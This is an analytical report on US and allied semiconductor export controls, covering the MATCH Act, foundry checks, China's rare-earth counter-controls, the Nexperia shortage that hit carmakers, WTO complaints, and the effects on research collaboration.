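Members of both parties introduced the *MATCH Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, in April 2026. The first version went well beyond aligning countries' controls and added new bans covering all of China, including one on a type of etching tool that Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make. American toolmakers disliked the new bans as much as foreign toolmakers did, and within two weeks the bill's sponsor removed many of the restrictions, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under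 Pressure* (2026). The new version kept a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines and still required licences for servicing in restricted factories, but officials would no longer have to presume denial of those licences.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version by 36 votes to 8. It gave allies 240 days to comply, up from 150 (Hamamoto, 2026). The bill then stalled until its supporters, helped by anger in Congress over the Megaspeed affair, attached it to the annual defence bill.

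On 8 December the House and Senate released separate drafts of the defence bill with identical text on export controls. *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the allies' deadline is back to 150 days, servicing at Chinese chip factories will need a licence, and the rules expire after five years. Foreign-owned factories in China are exempt. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that the text was softer than the original but would still stop exports of several critical tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). If the president signed the bill at the end of December, the allies' deadline would fall at the end of May 2027.

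Supporters argue that partial controls are unfair as well as leaving gaps. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish campaign group, complains that American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese rivals. Servicing can bring in up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income, according to ChinaTalk, so the difference is worth a lot of money. A law would also stop any president from trading away the controls in talks with Beijing while it was in force.

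The Dutch government objects mainly to the American claim of authority over Dutch exports. In written answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), the trade minister argued that each country is responsible for its own export law. He wrote that Dutch and EU policy is "country-neutral" and that an export control is not an export ban. Under the drafts he was describing, the American government would have to seek a presumption of denial for all of China. The dispute is therefore partly about legal method, since the Netherlands could refuse every licence for SMIC without accepting an obligation to do so.

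The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act, but it hardly seems soft on China, having intervened at the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. Sjoerdsma told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). The warning about ASML looks overstated for the bill's December text, which exempts foreign-owned factories and concentrates on advanced equipment. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported that Dutch MPs wrote to Congress arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary, and Sjoerdsma flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby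 against it.

ASML told the MPs that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. Sjoerdsma (2026) described a Chinese decree that gives such retaliation a legal basis by letting Beijing list foreign organisations that help carry out another country's extraterritorial rules. A Dutch company that obeyed the MATCH Act could therefore break Chinese rules. When asked whether European law could shield companies from the American rules, he said it had several ways to soften such measures, but he would not speculate about using them.

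The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill threatened €5–7 billion of ASML's sales. That would be 15–21% of its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, or roughly everything ASML expected to sell in China in 2026. But Morningstar thought ASML could redirect most of the machines to other customers.

ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act with President Reagan's attempt in 1982 to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered their companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. The comparison makes the Dutch position look a little stronger than it is, because Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy supply, while the bill mostly threatens the sales of a few companies. ChinaTalk also doubts that allies who put up with threats over Greenland would break with Washington over this. Japan has been much quieter than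 the Netherlands in public, though Tokyo Electron has at least as much at stake in servicing.

### Whether a servicing ban would work

Lithography machines need constant attention, and toolmakers keep staff at their customers' factories. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites expert assessments that China would struggle to keep its machines running without outside help. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to be useless within a year, but it is sceptical because most of the engineers servicing them in China are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories. Parts would be a harder problem, because an immersion machine's laser wears out and replacements usually come from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute.

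In October 2022 the American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA pulled their staff out of YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory. YMTC kept operating, and in early 2025 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that YMTC's flash memory was among the densest on the market. But ASML could still service YMTC's lithography machines, and flash memory depends more on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest. The case suggests that losing American engineers alone won't stop a factory, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if ASML's engineers left too.

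China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that American officials had told ASML they were concerned China might have the company's top technology. Sjoerdsma replied in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026) that the Dutch authorities currently had no reason to take enforcement action. He would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence.

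### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea has a different problem because its companies make chips in China. By common industry estimates, Samsung produces more than a third of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes about 40% of its working memory (DRAM) in Wuxi. Both plants depend on American tools and would have fallen under the October 2022 controls, but the United States gave the companies a one-year reprieve. In 2023 it replaced the reprieve with "validated end user" status, a standing permission to bring in tools without separate licences.

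On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It described the permissions as a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, since no US-owned chipmaker in China had the same treatment. BIS said it would license what the plants needed to keep operating, but nothing that expanded their capacity or upgraded their technology. It expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. South Korea's trade ministry responded mildly, saying it had told Washington that the plants' stable operation was important to global supply.

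The two governments reached a compromise just before the deadline. Reuters reported on 30 December 2025 that the United States had given both companies annual approvals for 2026. Under a plan that Bloomberg had described in September, the companies would list in advance the equipment and parts they needed for the year. This is far less work than filing 1,000 applications, but the companies cannot easily predict which parts will break, and they have to seek approval every year even though they plan investments over a decade. The United States could also threaten to withhold the approvals each year in talks with South Korea about other matters.

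The MATCH Act's exemption for foreign-owned factories would let Dutch and Japanese engineers keep working in Xi'an and Wuxi, but it apparently would not restore Samsung and SK Hynix's old status.

The December 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory affected Korea more directly because they covered Korean-made memory through the foreign direct product rule. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese buyers accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the first half of that year. Some of those purchases were stockpiling ahead of the ban. Demand from AI companies elsewhere soon exceeded supply, which reduced the impact of losing Chinese sales.

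### The checks on Taiwan's contract factories

A contract factory makes chips that other companies design, so it may not know what a chip is for or who will end up with it. In October 2023, BIS gave such factories a first set of warning signs to look for, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted. The warning signs did not stop Huawei from stockpiling TSMC dies through other companies. TSMC stopped supplying one Chinese customer, Sophgo, in October 2024 after TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a Huawei processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

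BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. A factory that makes an advanced logic chip, broadly one at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, must presume that the chip is a data-centre AI chip and needs a licence. There are two main ways to overcome this presumption. One is for the chip's designer to be approved by BIS, as Nvidia and Apple are, or to qualify as "authorized" under the rule. The other is for the factory, or an approved company that packages the chip, to confirm that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The usual limit is 30 billion.

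The factory estimates that number by multiplying the chip's area by the density of its manufacturing process. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the limit corresponds to

$$\frac{30{,}000}{91} \approx 330 \text{ square millimetres}.$$

A die of 665 square millimetres, the size Huawei used in its 910C, would count as about 60 billion transistors and fail the test. Packaging firms are part of the system because a designer could order several small dies from a factory and have another company join them into one large processor. The count therefore includes every transistor in the finished package.

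The November 2026 rule narrows the second route. Morrison Foerster explains that factories and packaging firms now have fewer ways to clear chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and that which ways they lose depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The change has received far less attention than the limits on remote access, but it may do more to prevent another Sophgo, because a factory can measure a die instead of relying on a middleman's possibly false answers about its customers. Small, honest designers will face delays, and factories may turn some of them away.

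Taiwan also tightened its own rules in June 2025 by adding Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted companies, so Taiwanese firms need their government's permission to supply them. At the end of 2025, TSMC lost its standing US permission for its factory in Nanjing and received an annual one instead, as the Korean companies did.

### Do unilateral controls only move sales to competitors?

American toolmakers have warned since 2022 that customers they have to refuse will buy from foreign rivals. Some use the warning to argue against the controls, others to argue for extending them to all toolmakers. The companies' accounts do not show the pattern that such switching alone would produce, with American firms' sales in China falling while Dutch and Japanese firms' sales there rose.

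| Company | China's share of sales early on | At the peak | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (machines only) | 14% in 2022 | 41% in 2024 | 33% in 2025 |
| Tokyo Electron (years to March) | about 25% in 2023 | 44% in 2024 | just over 40% in 2025 |
| Lam Research (years to June) | 26% in 2023 | 42% in 2024 | 34% in 2025 |
| Applied Materials (years to October) | 27% in 2023 | 37% in 2024 | about 30% in 2025 |

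China's share of sales jumped at all four companies. Chinese factories were buying everything the rules still allowed, partly to make ordinary chips and partly to build up stocks before the next restriction. Spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose from $28 billion in 2022 to $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in early 2023 to 46% in the quarter when the Dutch controls began. ASML said it was also filling old Chinese orders that had waited while other customers took priority, so stockpiling does not explain the whole increase.

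ASML has no American rivals in advanced lithography, so its gains can't have come from them. Tokyo Electron does compete with American firms such as Lam Research. In the year of the jump, Tokyo Electron's sales to China grew by roughly half in yen, while Lam's grew by nearly 40% in dollars. The difference is small enough to have other causes, such as the weak yen or the mix of products. But company totals could hide a shift to foreign suppliers at the factories that American firms are barred from supplying. In October 2025 a House committee reported that the five largest toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and that foreign firms had sold to some Chinese companies that American firms could not supply. Some sales did move to foreign firms, but the boom in unrestricted equipment was much larger.

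Since then the more serious competition has come from inside China. Naura, the country's biggest toolmaker, doubled its revenue between 2022 and 2024, to nearly 30 billion yuan. There is little reason to credit the controls, because Naura's growth did not accelerate after October 2022. Its revenue grew by 60% in 2021, 52% in 2022, 50% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. Years of subsidy contributed, and earlier American action against Huawei and SMIC may have too. Naura is now so large that even slower growth takes a lot of business from foreign toolmakers.

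Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were requiring chipmakers to use Chinese equipment for at least half of any new capacity. Combined sales to China by Japan's five largest toolmakers fell by 10% in the financial year that ended in March 2026, the first such decline. Nikkei Asia attributed the fall to China's promotion of its own industry, according to Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026). Chinese experts quoted by Global Times, a state newspaper, also blame Japan's export controls. The expected drop in China's share of ASML's sales, to about 20% in 2026, probably also reflects the end of the buying rush.

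The old worry that foreign competitors will take the sales that export controls block barely applies to lithography, because a buyer that ASML turns away has almost no other supplier. In etching and deposition, the MATCH Act would stop Tokyo Electron from taking an order that Lam Research has to refuse, but it would not stop China's Naura from taking it.

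## China's counter-controls, Nexperia and formal complaints

China can respond to American controls much faster by withholding minerals and parts that other countries need than by building up its own toolmakers. In early October 2025 it stopped exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Five days later it claimed authority over goods made anywhere in the world with certain Chinese rare earths. Before the end of the month, Honda had halted a car plant in Mexico. China and the United States then suspended much of what they had imposed that autumn, and those suspensions now run out in January 2027.

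### The Commerce Ministry's position

China's Ministry of Commerce continues to complain that American chip rules disrupt supply chains and stretch the idea of national security to cover ordinary trade. On 4 June 2026, four days after BIS issued its guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad, ministry spokesperson He Yongqian said the United States had "repeatedly abused export controls under the pretext of national security" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). She urged Washington to change course but announced no response.

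The ministry went further on 17 November, the day after BIS filed its rule on remote access. It accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). That is a fair description, since the rule can stop a Malaysian data centre from serving a Chinese customer. The ministry also said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. That claim is harder to accept, because the terms the White House published in 2025 included no promise to stop issuing chip rules.

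China also justifies its export controls on security grounds. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said they safeguard national security and help prevent international instability, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China can therefore hardly object to security controls in principle, only to how far they reach. In October 2025, it tried to extend its own controls about as far as the US controls.

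### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

Gallium is used in fast radio and power chips, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China refines almost all of the world's gallium and more than half of its germanium. It has required export licences for both since August 2023.

On 3 December 2024, a day after the American controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite. The ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls when it announced the ban. The timing and the stated reason both suggest that China was responding to the American controls, which is close to what the commenter on the 2022 rule had feared. The damage is less clear, because although prices rose sharply, Reuters reported in July 2025 that large amounts of antimony were still reaching American buyers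 through Thailand and Mexico.

Rare earths gave Beijing much more leverage. These metals go into the strong magnets in motors, disk drives and weapons, and China had 91% of the world's refining capacity in 2024, according to S&P Global. In April 2025, in response to President Trump's tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them to any country. *Tech War 2.0* (Teer, 2025), a brief from the EU's security research institute, describes how the controls reduced supplies to most countries as well as to the United States. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week that May because it lacked magnets.

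### The escalation of autumn 2025

The affiliates rule took effect on 29 September 2025 (DLA Piper, *US trade deal with China update*, 2025). Before then, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could usually still buy American goods unless BIS had listed it too. The new rule automatically restricted any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. Their holdings were added together, so the rule covered a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another.

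China announced its wider rare-earth controls on 9 October. According to Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025), the controls copied three American methods: a threshold for foreign goods with controlled content, a foreign direct product rule, and a 50% rule for affiliates. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required a Chinese licence for certain goods made abroad with even traces of Chinese rare earths. A German company could have needed Beijing's permission to ship a magnet to France. Officials would also have reviewed exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below case by case, almost the same threshold that BIS had set for Chinese factories in 2022.

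The ministry said the scope of its controls was limited and promised easier licensing, according to SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025). Three days later it complained that the affiliates rule had hit thousands of Chinese companies. But officials can hardly have written such detailed regulations in ten days, so the affiliates rule probably influenced the timing of China's controls more than their content.

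Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff and controls on critical software. He and Xi Jinping then met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed on a truce. Fortune (2025) reported that under the truce China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and end its investigations of American chip companies. According to the law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, the one-year suspension of the affiliates rule was in return for China delaying its October controls.

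The two sides presented the deal differently. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed mineral controls. China paused the October measures and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but it kept its April licensing requirements for seven rare earths.

BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2025) that suspending the affiliates rule would reduce licence applications by only 245 in a year. That figure leaves out the work of finding out who owns each customer and the sales that companies would have given up to avoid applying.

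### What happened after 9 November 2026

Under BIS's first suspension, the affiliates rule would have returned automatically on 10 November 2026. Five days before that, BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule suspended through 10 January 2027. China extended its own pause to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

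| Measure | Start | First suspension ended | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | 29 September 2025 | 9 November 2026 | suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | 9 October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 3 December 2024 | 27 November 2026 | suspended to 27 January 2027 |
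| China's licensing of seven rare earths | April 2025 | no suspension | in force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | no suspension | in force |

China also extended its suspension of measures against 27 American organisations by two months. It had put 16 of them on its export control list, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and the other 11 on its list of "unreliable" entities, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026).

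The suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony ends later than the other suspensions, but that is probably not a signal. The first suspension also ended 17 days after the pause on rare earths, and analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) consider the dates roughly aligned with the truce. American buyers of gallium and germanium still depend on Chinese licences. Two months is also a very short planning horizon for a manufacturer deciding whether to pay more for a supplier outside China.

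### How Nexperia's exports stopped

Nexperia makes transistors, diodes and other basic chips, which carmakers use in airbags, lights and power systems. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan. Nexperia's largest factory is in Hamburg, but the head of its Chinese unit says about 70% of its shipments before the dispute came from one assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). The parts are cheap, but carmakers can't easily replace them with parts that haven't passed the same reliability tests.

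The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. According to court papers cited in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), American officials told Dutch officials in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech. The papers also describe problems unrelated to US pressure. Zhang had dismissed several Dutch managers and ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his companies, about three times what it needed. Judges wrote that this "bordered on recklessness".

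A Dutch minister and a court then acted separately, though many accounts describe what happened as a government seizure. On 30 September, a day after the affiliates rule took effect, the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no Dutch government had used before. His order was meant to keep Nexperia's technology and production capacity available to Europe, and it allowed ordinary production to continue, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). In early October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended Zhang and placed Wingtech's voting rights under an administrator. Members of Nexperia's own board had brought that case.

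Beijing saw the two steps as coordinated under American pressure, according to the Dutch technology site IO+. On 4 October, Beijing barred Nexperia's Chinese facilities and their subcontractors from exporting.

### What the shortage cost carmakers

Carmakers had some chips in stock, so the effects took about three weeks to appear. Volkswagen and Volvo warned in late October that factories might close. Honda was among the first to stop production. It began adjusting output at its North American plants on 27 October and halted its plant in Celaya, Mexico, the next day, according to CDG News' *Honda trims profit outlook as tariffs and Nexperia fallout disrupt production* (2025).

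SemiMedia reported that Honda expected the shortage to reduce its North American sales by about 110,000 vehicles and its operating profit by about 150 billion yen. That is nearly 1.4 million yen (about $9,000) per lost sale, though most of the missing parts cost only a few cents each. Honda's Celaya plant can build about 200,000 cars a year, so a month's closure would account for only about 17,000 of the lost vehicles. Most of the shortfall must have come from Honda's other North American plants.

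Honda cut its worldwide sales forecast by 280,000 vehicles, from 3.62 million to 3.34 million, according to Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025). Of these, 165,000 were in Asia, where Honda faced stronger Chinese competition, so the chip shortage explains about two-fifths of the cut.

China lifted its ban on 9 November, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, but Honda's stoppages continued. Honda closed three joint-venture plants in China for five days from 29 December and two plants in Japan on 5 and 6 January, under plans reported in Adnkronos' *Honda to Cut Production in Japan, China due to Chip Shortage* (2025). European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026, according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026).

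### Which decisions caused the shortage

The affiliates rule restricted what Nexperia could buy from American suppliers but did not stop its chips from reaching carmakers. The chips stopped moving in October because China banned their export, and the stoppages of the following weeks resulted mostly from that ban.

China probably imposed the ban mainly because of the Dutch intervention. The ban applied only to Nexperia and came within days of the minister's order and the court's first measures. Tan thinks the ban was more likely a response to the change in American policy. That would explain the timing equally well, but it would less easily explain why Beijing would respond to an American rule by blocking a Chinese-owned company's exports to Europe.

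American policy made the Dutch intervention more likely. Karremans told parliament that no other country had put him under pressure. But his government acknowledged trying to secure an exemption from the affiliates rule for Nexperia, and Tan notes that Dutch officials had told the company that removing Zhang might help it get one. The minister could have acted on the wafer purchases alone, but he intervened the day after the American rule took effect, and the timing was probably not a coincidence.

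After 9 November the shortage had more to do with a split inside Nexperia than with China's export controls. Reuters reported on 31 October that the Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant, saying the plant had not met its payment terms. The plant's managers had already stopped following orders from the Netherlands. When China let exports resume, the plant, which packaged most of Nexperia's chips, was short of wafers. The Enterprise Chamber concluded in February 2026 that the split had severely disrupted production, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*. Wingtech blames the Dutch court for the split, while the Dutch managers blame Wingtech.

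### Nexperia in late 2026

Karremans suspended his order on 19 November 2025 as a goodwill gesture to China. The court's measures stayed in place, so Zhang remains suspended and Wingtech still cannot vote its shares. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation of Nexperia.

Nexperia now operates as two companies. The Chinese unit has found other wafer suppliers and restarted the Dongguan plant. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Its interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, says it has benefited from customers who want a supply chain without China, though he considers a reunion possible (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026).

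Wingtech and Nexperia have both gone to court. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reported that Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May 2026, seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia, and that the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia is suing Wingtech in Amsterdam for $2 billion, alleging that it built a rival supply chain, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop part of its Chinese lawsuit and stop obstructing Nexperia, or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Wingtech's revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026.

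The affiliates rule still influences Nexperia's future even though BIS has suspended it. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) describes a plan that, according to Wingtech, the court-appointed officials proposed. Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which outside investors would control. The officials say they are not currently seeking to divide the company, but warn that returning control to Wingtech would put Nexperia at serious risk because of export controls. If Wingtech, which is on the Entity List, held less than half of the Dutch side and no other listed company bought in, the affiliates rule would not automatically cover it. If the rule returns in January, Nexperia will still be wholly owned by Wingtech.

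### The threat of November 2026 and the Shenzhen talks

The ministry ended its statement of 17 November 2026 by threatening countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests" if the United States persisted with its limits on remote access (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). It did not specify the countermeasures, and it also asked for talks.

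The rule took effect two days later, the day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. The three leaders issued a declaration on nuclear risks, oil supplies and the United Nations. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that they reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. The remote-access rule, the seven rare earths still under licence and the future of the affiliates rule remained unresolved, and the truce was due to expire on 10 January.

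China's next known step was conciliatory. On 24 November, a day after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. China seems to have taken no countermeasure against the remote-access rule by early December.

China can respond faster to US measures. On 31 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security added more than 40 Chinese organisations to a forced-labour list, after months of restrictions by the American telecoms regulator. By 5 August China had tightened exports of drone parts to the United States and put six American organisations on a countermeasure list, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). Its restraint in November may reflect the negotiations over the truce. Beijing may also be waiting to see how strictly BIS licenses existing rentals, which can continue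 until 17 February.

### The World Trade Organization and the United Nations

China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022, two months after the first chip controls. It argued, among other things, that the controls discriminated between trading partners and broke the general ban on export restrictions. The United States agreed to talks but replied that the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security. If talks don't settle a dispute within 60 days, the complainant can usually ask for a panel to rule on it, but China appears never to have done so.

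The legal dispute would depend on Article XXI of the main trade treaty, which lets a country take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security in certain situations, including an "emergency in international relations". The United States holds that each country decides for itself whether this exception applies. WTO panels have rejected that view since 2019, and in December 2022 they rejected American security defences in cases about metal tariffs and about labels on goods from Hong Kong. China might therefore win. But the United States could prevent the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington blocked the appointment of new judges.

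A victory could also be awkward for Beijing, because China would probably need the same security exception to defend its present controls. In 2014 the WTO ruled against China's earlier export quotas on rare earths, in a case brought by the United States, the EU and Japan, and China dropped the quotas the following year.

In December 2021, China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. It urged governments not to place undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views. The Assembly adopted it with fewer than 80 votes in favour and more than 50 against, including those of the United States and most of its allies. It adopted a second resolution a year later over the same opposition. China was therefore campaigning against technology restrictions in general at least ten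 months before the October 2022 controls on AI chips.

A Chinese resolution of July 2024 on helping developing countries develop AI won much wider support. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote and with American support. It called for a non-discriminatory business environment but did not mention chip controls, which probably explains why Washington could accept it. None of these resolutions is binding, and there is no sign that they changed any American rule.

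### Do counter-controls deter new American rules?

*Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, finds that Beijing uses mineral controls to seek concessions in trade talks. The record suggests that this tactic can get particular rules rolled back but does much less to prevent new ones.

| Chinese measure | What the United States did next |
|---|---|
| Licensing of gallium and germanium, August 2023 | widened the chip controls in October |
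| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, December 2024 | issued the AI Diffusion Rule and new checks on chip factories in January |
| Licensing of seven rare earths, April 2025 | restricted Nvidia's H20 within days, then promised licences for it in July |
| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | suspended the affiliates rule in November and agreed to H200 sales in December |
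| Threat over the remote-access rule, November 2026 | let the rule take effect and blacklisted Megaspeed |

The controls on gallium and germanium brought no visible concession. The two rounds of rare-earth controls were more effective, probably because a lack of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks. Teer points out that Trump lowered tariffs and allowed H20 sales again soon after Beijing cut mineral supplies. But Nvidia was lobbying for the same sales, and the US government stood to collect a share of the revenue, so the mineral cuts can't fully explain the decisions on the H20 or the H200. The suspension of the affiliates rule is much better evidence that China's controls won concessions, because the two governments openly traded it for a delay of those controls.

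China has found it harder to prevent new rules. BIS issued its guidance on Chinese-owned companies about two weeks after Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, and filed the remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But earlier that month it had extended the suspension of the affiliates rule. Washington seems to be keeping the bargain it made while adding rules in areas the bargain doesn't cover. Chinese pressure may also have stopped rules that officials considered but never published, which would not appear in this record.

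The Netherlands backed down faster than the United States. Karremans suspended his order less than seven weeks after China blocked Nexperia's exports. Wingtech did not regain control, because that depended on an independent court. Tan proposes that allies threaten joint export controls whenever China uses exports this way against one of them. The threat could work if Beijing believed it, but countries with no stake in Nexperia would have had to risk their own supplies of Chinese minerals to protect Dutch car chips.

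Counter-controls also become somewhat less effective as China uses them. Nexperia's customers are now paying for assembly outside China, and each new factory in Malaysia or the Philippines makes another ban on exports from Dongguan less damaging. Controls on rare earths lose their effect more slowly, because other countries would need years to replace most of China's refining capacity.

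## Research collaboration and the growth of national computing

In January 2025, European AI researchers feared that the AI Diffusion Rule would stop them from training models on the EU's own supercomputers. The EU and participating countries buy these machines jointly through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Five of the nine machines it had commissioned by then, and three more it planned, were in countries in the rule's middle tier, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). Holger Hoos, a co-founder of a European network of AI laboratories, said he could not imagine why Washington would exempt Germany but not Luxembourg. He also warned that a new AI computing centre is out of date within three years, so even a finished machine would soon need more American chips.

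The quotas never took effect, so they can't have blocked any deliveries. In November 2026, every EuroHPC machine in operation ranked among the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, and Germany's JUPITER ranked fifth, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

The existing machines would probably have been safe even under the quotas. By their published specifications, four of the five in middle-tier countries were built with about 1,750 of Nvidia's older A100 chips between them, and the Bulgarian one with ordinary processors. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so together they come to

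$$1{,}750 \times 4{,}992 \approx 8.7 \text{ million},$$

about a third of what a single buyer could have ordered each year without a licence. Hoos's worry about replacements was better founded. The same allowance would have bought only about 450 B300s, and a larger order would have counted against the national cap unless an approved operator placed it.

### How the controls can reach a laboratory

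Universities that buy chips fall under the same rules as companies. A university in Beijing has needed a licence for advanced AI chips since 2022, and one in Kuala Lumpur has needed one since November 2026. The United States blacklisted several of China's national supercomputing centres, which serve academic users, before it introduced the first AI chip controls.

Published research is mostly outside the controls. Export law does not apply to technology or software that results from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish (Code of Federal Regulations (2023)). Sending a manuscript or an algorithm to a foreign co-author, a journal or the organisers of an open conference counts as publishing it if the aim is to make it public (Code of Federal Regulations (2024)). A professor in Texas can therefore write a paper on training methods with a colleague in Shanghai, exchange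 drafts and put the code online.

The exemption's limits matter most in chip research. It does not cover physical goods or controlled technology that a laboratory receives to do the work. A university also loses the exemption if it accepts a contract that lets a sponsor approve publications or that excludes foreign nationals, according to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*. A chip-design project that uses a manufacturer's confidential data could need a licence even if the professor publishes the results.

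American law also treats sharing controlled information with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which affects universities with foreign students and staff. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* calls this a "deemed export". Using a chip does not usually involve learning how to make it, so a Chinese doctoral student in Michigan can normally train a model on the university's Nvidia servers. The student's adviser would have to be more careful about sharing unpublished details of an advanced manufacturing process with the student.

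A control on models can affect foreign researchers much more than a control on chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it withdrew the models for everybody (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). It restored them on 1 July. If BIS wrote a similar rule for the use of chips, American universities would have to sort their students by nationality.

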